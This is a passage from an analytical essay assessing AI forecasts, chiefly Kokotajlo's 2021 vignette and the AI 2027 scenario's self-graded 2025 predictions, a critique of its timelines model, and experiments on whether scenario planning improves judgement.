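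Kokotajlo's score of 54 percent can be compared with the record of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that makes predictions for the following year and grades them itself. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), 33 of 69 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. That is 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial success counts as half. Counting partial successes the same way raises Kokotajlo's score to 67 percent.

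The predictions in the State of AI Report did nearly as well as Kokotajlo's well-known scenario, but the two sets weren't equally hard to get right. The report's predictions cover only the next 12 months and tend to be about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Kokotajlo looked up to three years ahead, and many of his claims extended existing trends. Without a common set of questions, nobody can tell which forecaster was better.

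### AI 2027 against 2025

AI 2027 offers a better test because it was published before the outcomes were known. It was written forward from the present, one period at a time. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, and more than 100 people commented on it. There is no published list of which events came from the exercises, so the scenario's record can't show whether role play improved its forecasts.

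AI 2027's writers graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in their scenario. A measure that took ten months to reach the level the scenario gave it after six and a half months was moving at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The overall figure for the quantitative predictions was also roughly 65 percent. The writers said in July 2026 that the pace was closer to 75 percent, and in August they put it at 70 to 90 percent.

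The story runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. If the pace stayed constant at 65 percent of the story's, the world would reach the story's endpoint in mid-2029. At 75 percent it would get there in late 2028, and at 90 percent in spring 2028. These dates span more than a year, and much of the difference comes from how the writers combine their measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives totals of 58 to 66 percent by different methods, while the average over individual predictions was 75 percent and the median 84, because a few slow measures pulled the totals down.

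One of these was how much AI already speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, so the low grade on this measure mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point rather than slow progress since then. Revenue at the leading company was ahead of the scenario's forecast. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. In February 2026 the project's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released a year earlier, but it was very unsure because companies reveal so little.

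The story also makes predictions without numbers, such as that advertisements in mid-2025 would present AI agents as personal assistants. The writers commented on how each of these had held up. That is more than most forecasters do, and the headline grade they gave themselves is unflattering. But they chose the measures, the weights and the wording of the comments, and an outsider might have chosen others.

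A bigger limitation is that the grading covers the least controversial part of the scenario, 2025, when companies release better models and spend more money. The claims that made AI 2027 famous come later, when AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, and when the American and Chinese governments respond. A pace of 65 or 90 percent in 2025 is weak evidence of whether that acceleration will happen. If it does, the assumption of a constant pace also fails. Few of the political events, which matter most for a policy test, can be graded yet.

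A pace below 100 percent isn't much of a surprise for the writers. The story's dates were closer to the single year they thought most likely than to their median forecasts, which were somewhat later. Grading the story therefore isn't quite the same as grading their forecasts.

### What outsiders made of it

Much of the detailed outside criticism concerns the mathematical model behind the dates. The pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique of it in June 2025. The model starts from the length of tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of this length takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

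If the first doubling in task length takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. Under the model, AI would therefore complete tasks of unlimited length in a little over four years, however short the tasks it can complete today.

The starting point barely affects this forecast, though it should matter a great deal. Ten doublings take about 33 months and 20 take about 44. So if today's AI could complete only tasks a thousand times shorter, which means ten more doublings, the forecast would be only 11 months later. With a steady five months per doubling, it would be 50 months later. titotal concluded that the forecast depended mostly on the shape of the curve, and that the forecasters had given little evidence for that shape. He also found that a widely shared graph didn't match the model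 it was supposed to show.

The writers accepted and corrected some of these errors but still thought that progress could speed up in this way. One argument for this is that AI that helps with research may shorten each step. The AI Futures Project released what it called a significantly improved model in December 2025, and a month later explained how its forecasts had changed. The critique shows that the model gave the dates less support than its apparent precision suggested, though the story could come true even if the model is bad.

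Other forecasters, including the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, expect a much slower future than AI 2027 describes. But that expert has underestimated recent results on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. So far, AI 2027 has predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, and the typical expert slower progress. This doesn't mean the truth lies halfway between them, because the experts may still be right that high scores take a long time to change the economy, and AI 2027 could be right about what matters most even if events come a year later than it predicts.

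### A good forecaster or a good method

Kokotajlo's record is a much stronger reason to take his next forecast seriously than to think that other people should write scenarios.

People remember the 2021 vignette because it did well. If 20 people each write a history of the next few years, and each has a 10 percent chance of looking accurate by luck, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them will, and people will read that one afterwards. AI 2027 avoids this selection problem because it was famous before anyone could grade it, but it is a single case.

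The claims within one scenario also tend to succeed or fail together. If a writer correctly expects companies to keep building larger models, claims about cost, chips and revenue may all come true for that one reason, so 19 correct claims can largely reflect one correct expectation. The correction for grouped games applies here too. With a correlation of 0.2 between them (an invented figure), 35 claims provide about as much information as four or five independent ones.

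Nobody knows how accurate Kokotajlo's forecasts would have been without the story, because there is no comparison group. He might have made the same forecasts by spending an afternoon writing a list. Perhaps he stood out in 2021 because he took AI progress seriously when few others did, and then extended some fairly simple trends. But he might be right that writing the story made him notice how those trends would affect each other.

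Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people directly to forecast AI progress during 2025, which could supply part of that comparison. But Epoch wrote the analysis with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, and the questions partly track the future that AI 2027 describes. Respondents also chose to take part, and many may already have read scenarios. A fair comparison would assign people at random.

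### Trials of scenario planning

A few researchers have tested how scenario planning affects judgement. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that it improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains or as losses. This is useful to anyone who has to choose between policies, but the students were working on an exercise, and the experiment didn't measure whether they could predict anything.

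In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experienced professionals to judge long-term investments in transport before and after using scenarios. The scenarios didn't make them consistently more or less confident. Their opinion of an investment went up if it was useful in the scenario they worked with and down if it wasn't. Those who worked through several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

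The effect of a single scenario is worrying for policy tests because the scenario's writer decides whether the investment is useful in it, so the experts were partly responding to the writer's choice. An official who reads only Plan A will probably think better of the deal, and one who reads only a story about its collapse will think worse of it, though neither has learned how likely either story is. The preference for flexibility is more encouraging, because it makes sense for someone who can't tell which future is coming and agrees with what Lempert's group found by computer.

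Neither trial scored forecasts against later events. Tetlock did, and found that scenario exercises made his more open-minded experts less accurate. Green's role players forecast much more accurately than people who only thought about a conflict. This may be because his players faced opponents who could refuse them, whereas Tetlock's experts filled in ever more detailed possibilities on their own. But this is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

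A trial could test whether scenarios and role play improve forecasts about AI policy. The organisers would write 30 questions about the next year, half on technical measures and half on what governments and companies will do, and randomly divide forecasters into four groups. One group would only forecast. Before forecasting, the second would write a scenario, the third would read someone else's, and the fourth would role-play the situation. Every group would get the same total time. The reading group matters because most officials will only read scenarios, not write them or act them out. If role play helps in the way Green's studies suggest, the role-play group should do better mainly on the questions about governments and companies.
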